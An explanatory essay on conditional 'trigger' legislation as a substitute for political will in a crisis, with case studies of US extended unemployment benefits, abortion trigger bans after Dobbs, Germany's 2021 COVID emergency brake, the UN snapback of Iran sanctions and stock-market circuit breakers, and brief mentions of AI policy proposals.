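# Conditional legislation and automatic triggers as substitutes for political will after a crisis

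## What a trigger law is and what it is meant to replace

A legislature passes a trigger law in advance, but the law's main effect starts only if a stated condition is later met. Automatic budget cuts work this way, as do the rules that halt share trading after a steep market fall. People have proposed the same mechanism for AI, such as a tax on AI companies that rises with unemployment. Supporters hope it will allow a difficult measure to take effect without a new vote in the middle of a crisis.

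The United States has had a trigger law for unemployment benefits for more than fifty years. In a recession, many people are still looking for work when their regular benefits run out. Under the *Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970*, a state with high enough unemployment pays these people for up to thirteen more weeks, and the federal government covers half the cost. The act uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of jobs that the insurance covers. Over the latest thirteen weeks, that rate must be at least 5% and at least 120% of its average over the same weeks of the two previous years. The second test excludes states where unemployment is always high but has not got worse.

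The pandemic triggered the law in the spring of 2020. Kansas and the Virgin Islands were among the places that met both tests in the week ending May 23, and the U.S. Department of Labor (2020) announced that eligible workers there could collect the extra weeks of benefits starting the week of June 7. Congress did not have to vote to start those payments. In calmer times the law is inactive. In April 2026, when the national insured rate was 1.2%, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) listed no state as "on".

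Anyone drafting a trigger law has to settle the same few parts.

| Part | What it is | In the 1970 act |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The event or state of the world that makes the law take effect | Unusually high unemployment in a state |
| Indicator | The quantity that officials measure to decide whether the condition holds | The insured unemployment rate over thirteen weeks |
| Threshold | The value of the indicator at which the law takes effect | 5%, and 120% of the average for the two previous years |
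| Certifier | The person or body that declares the condition met | The state agency, with the Secretary of Labor publishing the result |
| Consequence | What the law does after certification | Up to thirteen more weeks of benefits |
| Escape clause | A provision inside the law that allows a suspension in stated circumstances | None in the sections on payment and timing |
| Switch-off rule | The test that ends the consequence | Payments stop in the third week after either test fails, but run for at least thirteen weeks |

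Certification here is routine clerical work, as the drafters intended. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-49* (2020), from that December, is a table with an entry for each state. California, at 9.66%, had been triggered on since June 7. Alabama had triggered off on September 26. Its rate was still twice that of earlier years, but at 1.55% it was well below the 5% floor.

A drafter should distinguish the condition from the indicator used to measure it, as the 1970 act shows. The insured rate leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits and moved on to an extension, so in a long slump it can fall while unemployment stays high. Bell, Hedin and colleagues, in *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*, found that in some states up to 30% of people on unemployment benefits were losing the extension because of this. The act lets states add a different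 indicator, the total unemployment rate, with a threshold of 6.5% and a milder comparison with earlier years. Arizona's extended benefits ended on December 12, 2020, when its total rate was 7.4%, high enough to have continued them under the optional test.

Escape clauses are more common in trigger laws whose automatic consequences are painful. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, the 1985 law that required automatic spending cuts if the deficit was too high, included exceptions for war and recession.

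### Policy windows

The alternative to a trigger law is to wait for the crisis and legislate then. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of when that works in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based largely on interviews with people in federal health and transportation policy. Kingdon described three mostly independent streams. The first is problems, which are whatever officials and the public are worried about at the moment. The second is proposals, which specialists develop over years, often before anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which covers elections, the public mood and who holds which office. When the three line up, they create a policy window, a short period in which a measure that is normally blocked can pass.

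Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) draw out what this implies about timing. Attention usually jumps to another problem before anyone has had the chance to consider options from scratch, so the proposal has to exist before the crisis does. Even then the policymakers need both a motive and an opportunity to pick it up, and most windows close before anyone uses them. (Kingdon's framework rests on case studies. It does not supply a measured rate of failure, or a figure for how many months a window lasts.)

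Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, follows Kingdon in saying that a policy window can close when the problem seems fixed, people give up, the crisis passes, the staff change, or supporters never settle on a single proposal. A half-measure can make a problem seem fixed. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that a window may close before there is enough evidence for a workable solution, a particular difficulty with a new technology. A bill in Congress also has to get through committees and two chambers, and attention can shift elsewhere during that time.

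Unemployment benefits also show how support can end before the problem does. In 2008 Congress set up a separate, temporary program of extra benefits that lasted only as long as Congress kept renewing it. The last renewal carried it to the start of January 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). By the Economic Policy Institute's later count, 27 states would still have been paying longer benefits in 2014 if the law had set the cutoff at 6% unemployment, and 37 if it had set the cutoff at 5%.

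A trigger law still needs a political window in which to pass, but that window can come before the crisis it addresses. Supporters can use a quiet year, or the aftermath of a smaller scare, to decide the response to a larger one.

### How enactment reverses the default

To pass an ordinary federal law, supporters need a majority in the House, the president's signature and, in most cases, the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The 60-vote threshold comes from the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators hold up a bill by refusing to end debate. Greene (2026) explains in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, and will still need Republican votes for most legislation.

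A trigger law shifts the need to pass a bill from a measure's supporters to its opponents. Once the law has passed, the measure takes effect when the condition is met, even if Congress does nothing further. Opponents can seek a repeal, which removes the law, or a waiver, which cancels the consequence in one instance and leaves the law in place. Either way, they must win over the House, the Senate and the president.

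Suppose 45 senators support a measure that has not been enacted. They are 15 votes short of the 60 needed to bring it to a vote. If an earlier Congress has already enacted it as a trigger law, opponents need those 60 votes to bring a repeal to a vote. Any 41 senators can stop them, so the 45 supporters are four more than necessary. A group with enough votes or vetoes to stop a repeal or waiver is a blocking coalition. A House majority is one, and so is a president who will veto, backed by just over a third of either chamber. Since an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto if everyone votes.

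The reversal happens only if the consequence is automatic. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, distinguished "hard" from "soft" budget triggers. A hard trigger takes effect unless Congress and the president change or override it. A soft trigger requires something milder, such as a report or a plan, and supporters still need 60 Senate votes after the report arrives.

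Some bills escape the 60-vote rule, mainly through budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills that change taxes, the debt limit or mandatory spending (spending that continues under standing law without a yearly vote). The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that nobody can filibuster such a bill, but the Senate tightly controls its contents, chiefly through the "Byrd rule", which keeps out provisions with no more than an incidental effect on the budget. A tax that rises with unemployment might well qualify, but a ban on training certain AI models almost certainly would not.

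Another exception covers agency rules. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can, for a limited period, overturn a new rule by a resolution that cannot be filibustered (Reynolds, *The Senate's Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act*). Congress can also write a fast track into other statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* gives war powers and trade law as the familiar cases.

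Opponents of a trigger can also use these exceptions to undo it. If the trigger's consequence is a tax or a benefit, 51 senators can later use reconciliation to remove it, and the 41 defenders cannot block them. If the consequence is an agency rule, a simple majority in each chamber can strike it down with the president's agreement. The measures that are easiest to enact by simple majority therefore tend to be the easiest to undo.

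The 60-vote rule may not last. It is a Senate practice, not part of the Constitution, and a simple majority can in effect override it. President Trump was pressing Senate Republicans to do so in August 2026, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Democrats are now divided over whether to end the filibuster, and on December 1 their leader, Chuck Schumer, would not say whether it would go, according to Stella's *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* (2026). Without the 60-vote rule, the House or a presidential veto could still protect a trigger law, but a group of 41 supportive senators no longer could.

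### What a trigger law is not

Emergency powers also lie dormant until something goes wrong, but an official chooses whether to use them. The federal health secretary, for example, decides whether events call for declaring a public health emergency, and no numerical threshold binds the secretary. The certifier of a trigger law has no such choice, at least on paper, though the law becomes more like an emergency power as its condition leaves more to the certifier's judgment. Some laws combine the two forms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress required states to keep people enrolled in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and at first tied the end of that requirement to the end of the declared emergency. GAO's *Economic Downturns* (2025) notes that this left both patients and state agencies unsure how long the coverage would last.

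A sunset clause ends a law on a set date, regardless of conditions at the time. The temporary benefits program of 2008 had one. A trigger law may also contain a sunset clause, as the 1970 act does. From late 2010, the act let states compare their unemployment with the three previous years instead of two, which made it easier to stay "on" through a long slump. That option expired on December 31, 2013.

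Routine indexation adjusts a law's numbers regularly, usually by small amounts. GAO gives the example of Canada, which recalculates a three-month average unemployment rate every month for each of 62 regions. The rate determines how long unemployment benefits last in a region, how large they are and how many hours a person must have worked to qualify. A trigger law stays dormant until its condition is met and then makes a large change at once, which gives opponents a moment to organize around. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a trigger with many small steps would behave much like an index.

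Voluntary promises also set a condition and a consequence, but they are not backed by a statute. In AI, they take the form of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to adopt specified safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a specified capability. The company can change its promise without the approval of the House, the Senate or the president, so the promise leaves the legal default unchanged.

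### Policy triggers and penalty triggers

Trigger laws also differ in whether anybody wants the consequence. In a policy trigger, legislators want the consequence itself. Congress passed the 1970 act because it wanted jobless people to get the extra weeks of benefits. In a penalty trigger, the consequence is deliberately unwelcome, so that legislators will agree on something else first. The Budget Control Act of 2011 scheduled automatic spending cuts from January 2013 unless Congress enacted at least $1.2 trillion of deficit reduction over ten years.

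Congress did not enact it, and sequestration began. These automatic across-the-board cuts in federal spending, which take effect when a budget rule is broken, are still running, and the penalty trigger now reduces payments made under the policy trigger. The U.S. Department of Labor told states in *Implementation of Sequestration under the Budget Control Act of 2011* (2026) that the federal half of extended benefits was subject to a 5.7% cut in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. On a weekly payment of $300, that cut lowers the federal share from $150 to about $141.45, and the state must cover the other $8.55 unless it has changed its own law to pay the worker less. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three colleagues proposed the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which would revise the thresholds of the 1970 act and exempt benefits under that act from sequestration.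 The bill will need 60 votes in the Senate unless the Senate changes its rules or takes it up through reconciliation.

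## Deciding whether to enact a trigger now or wait for a crisis

Supporters of a measure that cannot pass this year can put it into a trigger law. Or they can keep a draft ready and wait for a crisis to open a policy window. The trigger is a good substitute for that later vote only if four premises hold:

1. A conditional version of the measure can pass now, when an unconditional one cannot.
2. Officials will recognize the condition when it occurs.
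3. The consequence will take effect without a further vote.
4. No majority will undo it at that moment.

### Why a condition makes a measure easier to pass

A condition reduces what opponents expect to lose. A company that faces a certain $100 million tax next year will fight it hard. If the company instead sees a 20% chance of paying the same amount in ten years, its expected loss is $20 million, which is worth about $12 million today at 5% annual interest. The legislators who vote for the tax may have left office before anyone pays it.

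The people a trigger would hurt may also not yet know that it would affect them. The Conversation's *What triggers the trigger laws that could ban abortions* gives the example of a 2013 Illinois law that would end the state's expansion of Medicaid if the federal share of the cost fell below 90%. The expansion was due to start in January 2014, so most of the people who could lose coverage did not have it yet.

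The same reasoning applies to supporters, whose gain is just as distant. A condition therefore helps only if it weakens opposition more than support. One way to do this is to combine the trigger with something opponents want immediately. For example, Germany's state leaders accepted an automatic return to lockdown in the same agreement that let them reopen, and Russia and China accepted the automatic return of United Nations sanctions on Iran in the resolution that lifted them.

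This advantage shrinks as the condition becomes more likely to be met. The company's expected loss rises from $12 million back toward $100 million, and its lobbying will probably increase too. Congress has repeatedly waived the automatic cuts in its own budget rules, and the AI company Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. A drafter should therefore estimate a trigger's chance of survival from the likely politics of the crisis, which may be very different from the politics when the trigger was enacted.

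### Comparing a trigger with waiting

Some rough arithmetic helps to show which premise matters most. Give a value of 1 to a perfectly designed measure that is in force from the first day of the crisis, and 0 to no measure at all. Then:

*value of the trigger = chance it passes × chance it takes effect when it should × chance it survives × fit*

"Fit" is how much good the old measure does in the new crisis, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded. Legislators who write a measure during the crisis can fit it better to events, but it arrives late:

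*value of waiting = chance that a window opens and supporters use it × (better fit − cost of delay)*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the trigger has a 50% chance of passing, an 80% chance of taking effect when it should and an 80% chance of surviving, with a fit of 0.6. Its value is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.19. Suppose also that a crisis has a 40% chance of producing a window that supporters manage to use, and that the new measure would have a fit of 0.9, minus 0.3 for the delay. The value of waiting is then 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 0.24, which is higher than the trigger's.

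In this version, the trigger would come out ahead if its chance of passage were above 62.5%. But supporters whose bill fails can still wait for the crisis. A trigger that has already passed is worth 0.384 and waiting is worth 0.24, so trying for the trigger first and falling back on waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.384 + 0.5 × 0.24, or about 0.31, which beats waiting from the start. A low chance of passage is a reason to spend less effort on the attempt, but not to skip it unless a failed attempt would spoil the later one.

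The more useful comparison is therefore between waiting and a trigger that is already law. The last column below gives the value of each factor at which the two are equal, with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger takes effect when it should | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Trigger survives | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fit of the old measure | 0.6 | 0.375 |
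| A window opens and supporters use it | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Fit of the new measure | 0.9 | None: with a perfect fit, waiting is still worth only 0.28 |
| Cost of delay | 0.3 | None: with no delay at all, waiting is still worth only 0.36 |

On these numbers, enacting the trigger now is better than waiting, because a measure written during the crisis would fit it better but would too often fail to pass. Waiting is better only if the crisis seems very likely to create a real chance to legislate, or if the trigger has no more than a 50 percent chance of surviving. The formula leaves out false alarms, so if a trigger could impose a painful measure when there is no crisis, a drafter should subtract the expected harm from the trigger's value.

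### State abortion bans after *Dobbs*

On June 24, 2022, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, overturning *Roe v. Wade* (1973). Thirteen states had already passed laws to ban most abortions if that happened. The bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota took effect as soon as the Court published its opinion. Missouri's attorney general certified that state's ban less than ten minutes after the decision (The 19th, 2022). By July 5, officials had certified every ban that needed it except Wyoming's (The 19th, 2022). The laws in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas required a 30-day wait after the Court's formal judgment, which came several weeks after the opinion, so their bans began on August 25 (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Three more GOP-led states enact abortion 'trigger laws'*, 2022).

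Abortion trigger laws passed easily in part because *Roe* made them unenforceable. Mic's *What you need to know about "trigger laws"* quotes Daniela Kraiem, who worked on women and the law at American University, as saying in 2017 that they were once "largely symbolic". Louisiana passed its law in 2006, when a legislator could vote for it without facing any patient or doctor it affected.

A Supreme Court ruling is about as clear a condition as a drafter could choose, but North Dakota still certified too early that the condition for its abortion ban had been met. On June 28, the state's attorney general certified that the Court had issued its judgment. The Court had issued only its opinion, so a state court found the certification premature, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The attorney general certified again on July 27, the day the ban was due to start, which moved the start to August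 25. That day, a judge blocked the ban while considering a clinic's challenge to it.

None of the bans needed another legislative vote, and the main threat to them in the first months came from the courts. On July 5, Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to let the state resume enforcement while lawsuits went ahead. By July 21, a judge in Louisiana had blocked that state's ban for the third time, according to Style Magazine's *Where state abortion bans stand amid legal challenges*. In 2023 the Guttmacher Institute, which studies abortion policy, listed the trigger bans in Utah and Wyoming as blocked. Opponents had little reason to sue while the laws were unenforceable, so the lawsuits came all at once when the laws took effect. A drafter should expect the same for any dormant law that touches constitutional rights, and should consider both repeal and adverse court rulings when estimating the law's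 chance of survival.

These laws are weaker evidence that a trigger can replace political will, because in most of the 13 states the will was still there. In PBS's *What are trigger laws?* (2022), the historian Mary Ziegler described them as expressing an intent to ban abortion as soon as that became legally possible. Most of the legislatures could probably have passed a ban after the ruling, but the trigger saved them time. The Texas legislature, for example, holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so without a special session it could not have voted until January 2023, more than four months after the state's trigger ban took effect.

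A legislature that no longer supports a trigger can repeal it before its condition occurs. Illinois enacted an abortion trigger law in 1975 and repealed it in 2017, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Trigger law*, so it had no trigger ban when *Roe* was overturned five years later.

Truthout's *Overturning Roe would immediately activate abortion penalties in 13 states* objects that a trigger of this kind escapes democratic accountability. Louisiana's ban took effect 16 years after the vote, binding people who had no chance to punish or reward the legislators responsible. Old statutes also bind people who never voted on them, and a later legislature can repeal a dormant law, as Illinois did. But an ordinary law produces complaints and court cases from its first year, which prompt legislators to revise it. Without these, a dormant law is more likely to reach the crisis unrevised. A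 scheduled review would reduce that problem but give opponents a regular occasion to attack the law.

### Germany's emergency brake

Germany tried the same infection threshold twice in the spring of 2021, first in a political agreement and then in a statute. On March 3, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to loosen the national lockdown in steps, with an "emergency brake." If the number of new infections per 100,000 people over seven days stayed above 100 for three days in a row in a state or region, the rules in force until March 7 would return there on the second working day afterward. The wording appears in the record of the leaders' next meeting, on March 22 (German Federal Government, *Videokonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder*, 2021).

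Germany's COVID rate had fallen below 60 per 100,000 in February. DW's *Germany's COVID rate exceeds critical 100 in 100,000* (2021) reported that it reached 103.9 on March 21. The next day, the leaders promised to apply the brake consistently, but some did not. DW's *German states must do more to fight virus, Merkel says* quoted Merkel saying on television on March 28 that the brake was "not respected everywhere".

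Nobody disputed the infection figures, but the brake was weak because the states have power over health rules and each state government had to put it into its own regulations. *Merkel's last stand* (Rinke and Carrel, 2021) describes state leaders under pressure from business and voters to reopen, with a federal election due in September. Merkel insisted that places above 100 had "no leeway". Armin Laschet, who led North Rhine-Westphalia and hoped to succeed Merkel, replied that his state had applied the brake in all its districts, DW reported. His version still let people visit some shops if they tested negative.

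The federal government then wrote the brake into national law. The cabinet approved a bill on April 13, and parliament passed it on April 21 amid "huge protests", as Medical Xpress' *Germany pulls virus 'emergency brake' but not all on board* (2021) described them. The threshold was still 100 on three consecutive days. Above it, a household could meet only one other person, hotels and restaurants closed, and people had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. unless they had a good reason not to. Most shops could offer appointments to customers with a negative test while the figure was under 150. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person. These details come from the German Federal Government's *Nationwide emergency brake passed* (2021).

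Most importantly, the restrictions no longer depended on state leaders acting. The law took effect on April 23 and the restrictions on April 24, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* (2021). Around 351 districts and cities, most of the country, were then above the threshold of 100, The Local reported. Local authorities had to announce that the brake applied, but they could not decide whether it did.

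Several people challenged the curfews and contact limits, partly because the law imposed them directly. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021) upheld the restrictions, accepting both the "self-executing" design and the threshold of 100. The judges counted two built-in limits in the law's favor, as the brake lifted in any district that stayed below 100 for five working days in a row and the whole scheme expired on June 30. No part of Germany spent the full two months or so under the brake. These early exits don't prove that the brake reduced infections, since vaccine supplies were also due to increase from April.

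The March agreement supports the premise that conditional measures pass more easily, because state leaders accepted in early March a lockdown that several of them resisted once it was due. But easier passage achieves little if the consequence depends on the same leaders agreeing again. The April statute is an example of waiting for a crisis. Parliament wrote it in the middle of the third wave, when anyone could look up which districts would close. It was politically possible partly because the first brake had failed in public. Rinke and Carrel cite a survey from that week in which two-thirds of people backed Merkel's approach and wanted more intervention in the states. Germany got a better-fitting measure by waiting, but 34 days passed between the national figure crossing 100 and the first restrictions under the statute. If the March agreement had bound the states directly, the old rules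 would have returned within days.

### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which lifted UN sanctions and included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) describes the procedure. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council's president then had to hold a vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief. If it did not pass, the old sanctions returned automatically.

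The wording of that vote reverses the effect of the veto. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution that imposed new sanctions. But neither could use a veto to stop sanctions from returning if a resolution to continue relief failed, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States could each have blocked that resolution alone.

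France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on August 28, 2025, to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. On September 19, a Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favor (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which lost by the same margin on September 26, as Iran International's *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback* (2025) reported. The sanctions returned the following night.

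The case strongly supports the premises about passage, automatic effect and survival. The Council adopted the clause unanimously in 2015, so Russia and China had agreed to the outcome they tried and failed to stop ten years later. Lifting the sanctions again would take a new resolution, which any of the three Western permanent members could veto.

Recognizing the condition was harder. The United States had tried to use the same clause in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. According to The Iran Primer, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members wrote that a country outside the deal could not use the clause. The Council's president that month, Indonesia's ambassador, declined to act on the American demand (Lederer, 2020, *UN security council rejects US call for sanctions against Iran*). The dispute was over who had the right to give notice. Drafters can settle that in advance by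 naming the certifier and stating how it can lose the role.

The argument returned in another form in 2025, when Russia held that the three European countries had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and that their notice was invalid. Russia and China now maintain that the sanctions ended for good on October 18, 2025, when Resolution 2231 was originally due to expire. They have acted on that view wherever the sanctions need a further Council decision. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a sanctions committee with no chair and notes that the two countries rejected the candidates for its panel of expert monitors in April 2026. By August, the dispute had held up the appointment of leaders to all the Council's committees for a record time, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

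On September 17, 2026, the Council voted on renewing the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favor and two abstained, but Russia and China voted against, and this time their vetoes blocked the measure. The sanctions remain in effect, and France is considering monitoring them with allies outside the Council, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The 2015 drafters made the return of the sanctions automatic but left the monitors' staffing to ordinary votes. A trigger law can fail in the same way if it creates a duty but leaves the budget, inspectors or appointments to later decisions that opponents can block.

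By 2025, it was also doubtful that the restored resolutions, which date from 2006 to 2010, still fit the situation. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, and inspectors could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Getting inspectors access had become one of the most urgent needs. The Europeans offered to delay the snapback if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed the stockpile and resumed talks with the United States. When the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement with the inspectors (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The Europeans could use the trigger to bargain, but they could not change which sanctions it would restore if bargaining failed.

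### Whether a trigger weakens support for acting now

A trigger may also do harm before any crisis arrives. Legislators who vote for one can tell the public they have dealt with the problem, then reject stronger measures as unnecessary. Campaigners lose their best argument, and donors and journalists turn their attention to other issues.

Germany's March agreement shows the danger. The reopening was certain and began within days, but its safeguard, a conditional brake, depended on the good faith of 16 state governments. The brake made the reopening look safer than it was. Without it to point to, state leaders might have reopened more slowly.

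Mississippi's legislators, however, kept legislating on abortion after passing a trigger law in 2007. In 2018 they banned most abortions after 15 weeks, and the lawsuit over that ban became *Dobbs*, the case that met the trigger law's condition. Those legislators belonged to an organized movement that wanted more than the trigger. Complacency is a greater risk for a measure that has less support and depends on public alarm.

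How much this matters depends on what the trigger displaces. In the illustrative numbers, an enacted trigger is worth 0.384 and waiting is worth 0.24. Suppose an unconditional law passed today would be worth 0.8 and, in the worst case, enacting the trigger destroys any chance of passing it. The trigger is still the better choice if that chance was below about 26%. At 26%, trying for the immediate law and falling back on waiting is worth 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.24, or about 0.385. Supporters of a measure with a 5% chance of passing this year therefore lose little by accepting a trigger. Supporters who are a few votes short should be much more suspicious when opponents offer one, since the offer may be meant to get them to give up the unconditional law.

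Drafters can reduce the risk by making part of the law take effect at once, such as a requirement to collect the indicator and publish it every month. Regular figures keep the problem in the news and make it harder for a legislator to claim that the matter is settled. If the trigger is offered in exchange for relaxing a rule today, as in Germany, supporters should insist that the consequence bind everyone directly before they agree to the relaxation.

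## Choosing the condition: indicator, threshold and timing

Publishing an indicator every month helps only if officials can measure it quickly and it changes early enough for the triggered consequence to do some good. Opponents should also find the result hard to dispute, and the people bound by the law should not be able to change it themselves.

These requirements often conflict. In an epidemic, deaths are harder to dispute than infections, but they come weeks later. A company's own tests may give the first sign that an AI model has a dangerous capability, but the company controls the tests.

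Stock exchanges come close to meeting all four requirements, because computers recalculate a share index every second. American exchanges have used an index to trigger trading halts since 1988, but they have had to change the thresholds three times.

### From the 1987 crash to today's trading halts

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Orders overwhelmed the exchanges, and price reports ran late. By midday on Tuesday, exchanges were suspending trading in stocks, options and futures without coordinating. Rumors spread that the clearinghouses, which guarantee payment between traders, were in trouble. A rally that afternoon prevented a worse crisis.

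President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, to investigate the October 1987 stock market crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) concluded that the markets had in effect tripped their own circuit breakers, in the form of "chaos and system failure", and that it would be far better to design orderly ones in advance. A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading across all markets when prices fall by a stated amount. Regulators intended it to replace a disorderly stop with a planned one, not to hold prices up.

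In May 1988 a group of senior officials proposed halting trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. One of them, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan, said, "Hopefully, we won't see a circuit breaker trigger" (*'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility*, Los Angeles Times). The exchanges adopted the rule that October.

The drafters made the mistake of writing the thresholds in points. A fall of 250 points was about 12% of the Dow in 1988, but after years of rising prices it was only 4.5% by July 1996. Officials had expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near 12% and 20%, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), but the exchanges did not raise them until January 1997, and then only to 350 and 550 points.

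At 2:36 p.m. on October 27, 1997, the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, which triggered a 30-minute trading halt. Within 24 minutes of reopening, its loss had passed 550 points, which closed the market for the day. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that the first halt had been unnecessary. Orders were going through normally, and most traders waited for the market to reopen. The Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. It rose 4.7% the next day.

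In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to catch the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes. Even a 10% drop would not have halted trading, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32.

The current rule for halting US stock trading dates from 2012. It compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its close the previous day. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

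Statutes can go out of date as the 250-point rule did. A threshold set in dollars or numbers of workers changes in meaning as the economy grows. If the law does not adjust the figure automatically, supporters will need a new vote to change it.

### The four halts of March 2020

As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the 7% rule halted American trading four times in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) records the events to the second.

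| Date | Time the S&P 500 was down 7% | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

A computer program received a new value of the index every second, compared it with the threshold and sent the messages that stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks. The main futures exchange, in Chicago, relied on a conference call. Its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute after each breach, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

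The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges and their regulatory body with advisers from large trading firms, considered eight alternatives to the S&P 500 as the trigger for trading halts. The group rejected anything that people trade directly, such as a futures contract, because a brief imbalance of orders can distort a single price and cause a false halt. It preferred the S&P 500 to the Dow because the S&P 500 covers many more companies. It also recommended that a separate organization run a backup calculation, since one company produces the index.

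It is less clear that the halts were needed. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that price swings subsided soon after trading resumed, and that every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But its members were judging their own rule, and prices might have settled without it. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with those in a comparison group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened, but the halts also increased trading and brought in buyers for the stocks that had fallen most. The overall result was favorable.

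Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the data as prices neared the thresholds, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The condition Brady and Greenspan had in mind was a market breaking down, but the indicator is a fall in prices, which can also happen when a market is working properly and the news is terrible. Chen suggests that regulators look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading. That would fit the condition better, but traders could argue about it for longer than about a 7% fall.

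### China's four-day experiment

China's main share index, the CSI 300, lost 45% of its value between June and August 2015. Regulators responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on January 1, 2016. A 5% move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On January 4, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and 7% at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, it was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58 a.m., after only about 13 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said that the breaker's "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute,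 calculated that shares had by then fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December.

Analysts told Fortune that the thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a strong reason to sell at once. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart.

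A threshold also has to suit how much its indicator normally varies. A 7% fall is seven times the usual daily move in a market that typically moves 1%, but little more than twice the usual move in one that typically moves 3%. Chen argues in Vereckey's article that China should have set a wider band than the United States for this reason.

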